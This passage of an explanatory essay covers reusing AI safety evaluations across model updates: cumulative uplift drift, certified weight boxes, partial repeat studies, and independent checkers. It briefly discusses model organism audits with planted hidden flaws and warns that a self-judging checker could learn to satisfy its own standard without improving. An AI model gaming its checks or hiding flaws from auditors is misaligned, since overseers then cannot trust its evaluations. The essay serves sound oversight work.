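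The FDA's guidance guards against small losses that build up over several updates, and gains in dangerous ability can build up too. Suppose version 1.0 scored 60% on a 400-question test of dangerous knowledge, and the developer accepts any update that scores no more than 3 points above its predecessor. If five updates each gain 3 points, every one passes, but version 1.5 scores 15 points above version 1.0, the only version that researchers tested with people.

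Testing each update for statistical significance would miss the cumulative rise. With 400 questions, a 3-point rise is smaller than its standard error, so each one would look like noise. The 15-point rise from version 1.0 to version 1.5 is more than four times its standard error, so comparing those two versions directly would clearly show it.

The developer should therefore compare every update with version 1.0 and allow 3 points in total. Version 1.2 would then fail. The 4 spare points in the reuse record are also a total for all updates, because a developer that started again with 4 points after each one would soon have no margin left. Comparing each update with its predecessor still helps to identify which update caused a problem.

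The new version should have all the tools and settings that customers will get, while version 1.0 should run as it did in the trial. If both versions get the new tools, the comparison will miss any increase in risk that the tools cause.

The original model also has to remain available. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) examines 22 model retirements by three providers and finds that the median time from release to retirement was about 16 months, with 17 of the models lasting less than two years. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from its own services in February 2026, although Google Cloud offered both for longer. Sonnet 3.7 is the earliest model in Anthropic's series of uplift ratios, and Haiku 3.5 is the model with the best-hidden flaw in its model organism exercise. A developer can keep a retired model's weights for its own tests, but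 outside researchers would need its permission to use them.

If the test has changed too, the developer can rerun version 1.0 on the new test. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, also allows comparing all generations on a fixed set of tasks. But a fixed set eventually becomes too easy, and its tasks may leak into the training data.

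### What a certified update guarantees

A mathematical guarantee could replace some bridging tests. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate how far a model's weights can move while its performance on an old task is certain to stay above a set level. They look for a region T of possible weights with this property:

Average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ, for every θ′ in T

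Here θ′ is a set of weights, x is an input, y is the correct answer, φ is a penalty such as the error rate, and δ is the highest average penalty the developer will accept. The guarantee holds for any training that keeps the weights inside the region, whatever data it uses. If a training step would take the weights outside the region, the method moves them back inside.

In practice, the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. For example, suppose a model has one weight, which multiplies its input by 2, and is correct whenever the output is above 5. An input of 3 gives 6. If the weight can vary from 1.9 to 2.1, the output stays between 5.7 and 6.3, so the model is correct for this input everywhere in the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues pass such ranges through every layer of a network and search for a large box that still meets the requirement. They add a margin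 because they can check only a sample of inputs. For accuracy, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence.

The calculated ranges become less precise in deeper and wider networks, so a useful guarantee is hard to obtain for a large model. The researchers certified only one whole network, a small handwritten-digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. For ResNet18, a larger image model, they certified and updated only the final classifier. For text, they trained a single linear layer on the output of frozen commercial language models, whereas post-training a chat model usually changes far more than one layer.

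Certifying uplift would be difficult even for a small model. A computer has to calculate φ from the weights and a sample of inputs, and the search for the box needs a smooth approximation of φ. Whether a novice succeeds depends on what they do with the model's answers, and nobody has a formula that connects this to the weights. The guarantee also covers only the weights, so a new tool could increase uplift without changing them, and a model from a new pretraining run would almost certainly fall outside the box.

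Developers may be able to certify a safeguard sooner. The text experiments included hate speech classifiers, and a misuse filter could have a similar design. A certificate could then guarantee that an updated filter still catches a minimum share of the kinds of requests in the old test. That would help a developer reuse an uplift result that depended on the filter.

### Repeating part of a study

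When a claim is unresolved, repeating part of the study may be enough. Suppose all 12 participants in the middle row of the results table would have received better advice at the same step, and that 20% of people reach this step. Researchers could start 200 new people at that step, randomly assigning 100 to version 1.0 and 100 to version 1.1. If about half of them get past the step, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 14 points. Since only 20% of people reach the step, that margin corresponds to at most about 3 points of overall success. A full trial would need about 1,300 people in each group to be as precise.

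Researchers can make this saving only if the update doesn't affect the other steps and people who start in the middle of a task behave like those who completed the earlier steps. The bridging test provides evidence on the first condition. Researchers could check the second by including a few people who do the whole task.

To partially repeat a model organism exercise, the developer could plant a single well-hidden flaw in a copy of the new version and run the full audit, including the human review. Finding the flaw once would provide little evidence about the detection rate, but missing it would be a strong reason to repeat the rest of the exercise.

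A developer can also make a narrower claim. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* allows lighter studies for limited uses, as long as the evaluator records the untested conditions as unresolved. For example, a developer might release a model only to vetted laboratories while the question about novices remains open. This costs less than a new trial and is more honest than applying the old trial's results beyond what they support, but it works only if the developer can control who gets access.

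### Who should check the justification

The developer has to write the justification, because only it knows what changed in training, but someone else should also approve it. Zhou and colleagues, writing about robots, warn that a checker that judges changes to itself could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting better. A company has a similar problem when it chooses the bridging test, sets the pass mark and wants to release the model.

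Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties do the checking, and that approved safety cases be stored in a registry so that overseers can trace changes between versions. For human uplift studies, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that developers work with government AI safety institutes where possible. These institutes could handle dangerous material securely and compare models from different companies.

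Outside checkers may not have time to redo every evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that leading developers average about two months between model releases. For most updates, a checker could approve the bridging test and its limits before the developer runs it, then rerun a sample. The checker would also need the power to require a new study when the test fails. The paper adds that checkers have to review their own methods even when a system stays the same, because new evidence may show that they miss something.

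A checker also has to know that the model has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested models from five providers over 13 months for a bias towards elite education in judging business pitches. The bias appeared in all 16 rounds of testing, but one model's detailed pattern of results changed within a year while its name stayed the same. None of the providers' contracts guaranteed a stable model or a notice period, and providers failed to keep their stated notice periods in both cases the researchers could check.

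An outside checker needs a full log of changes, access to the tested version and the saved data from the original study. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which the paper on verification organisations calls vague. If a developer won't provide the log or the tested version, the checker should treat the claim as unresolved.
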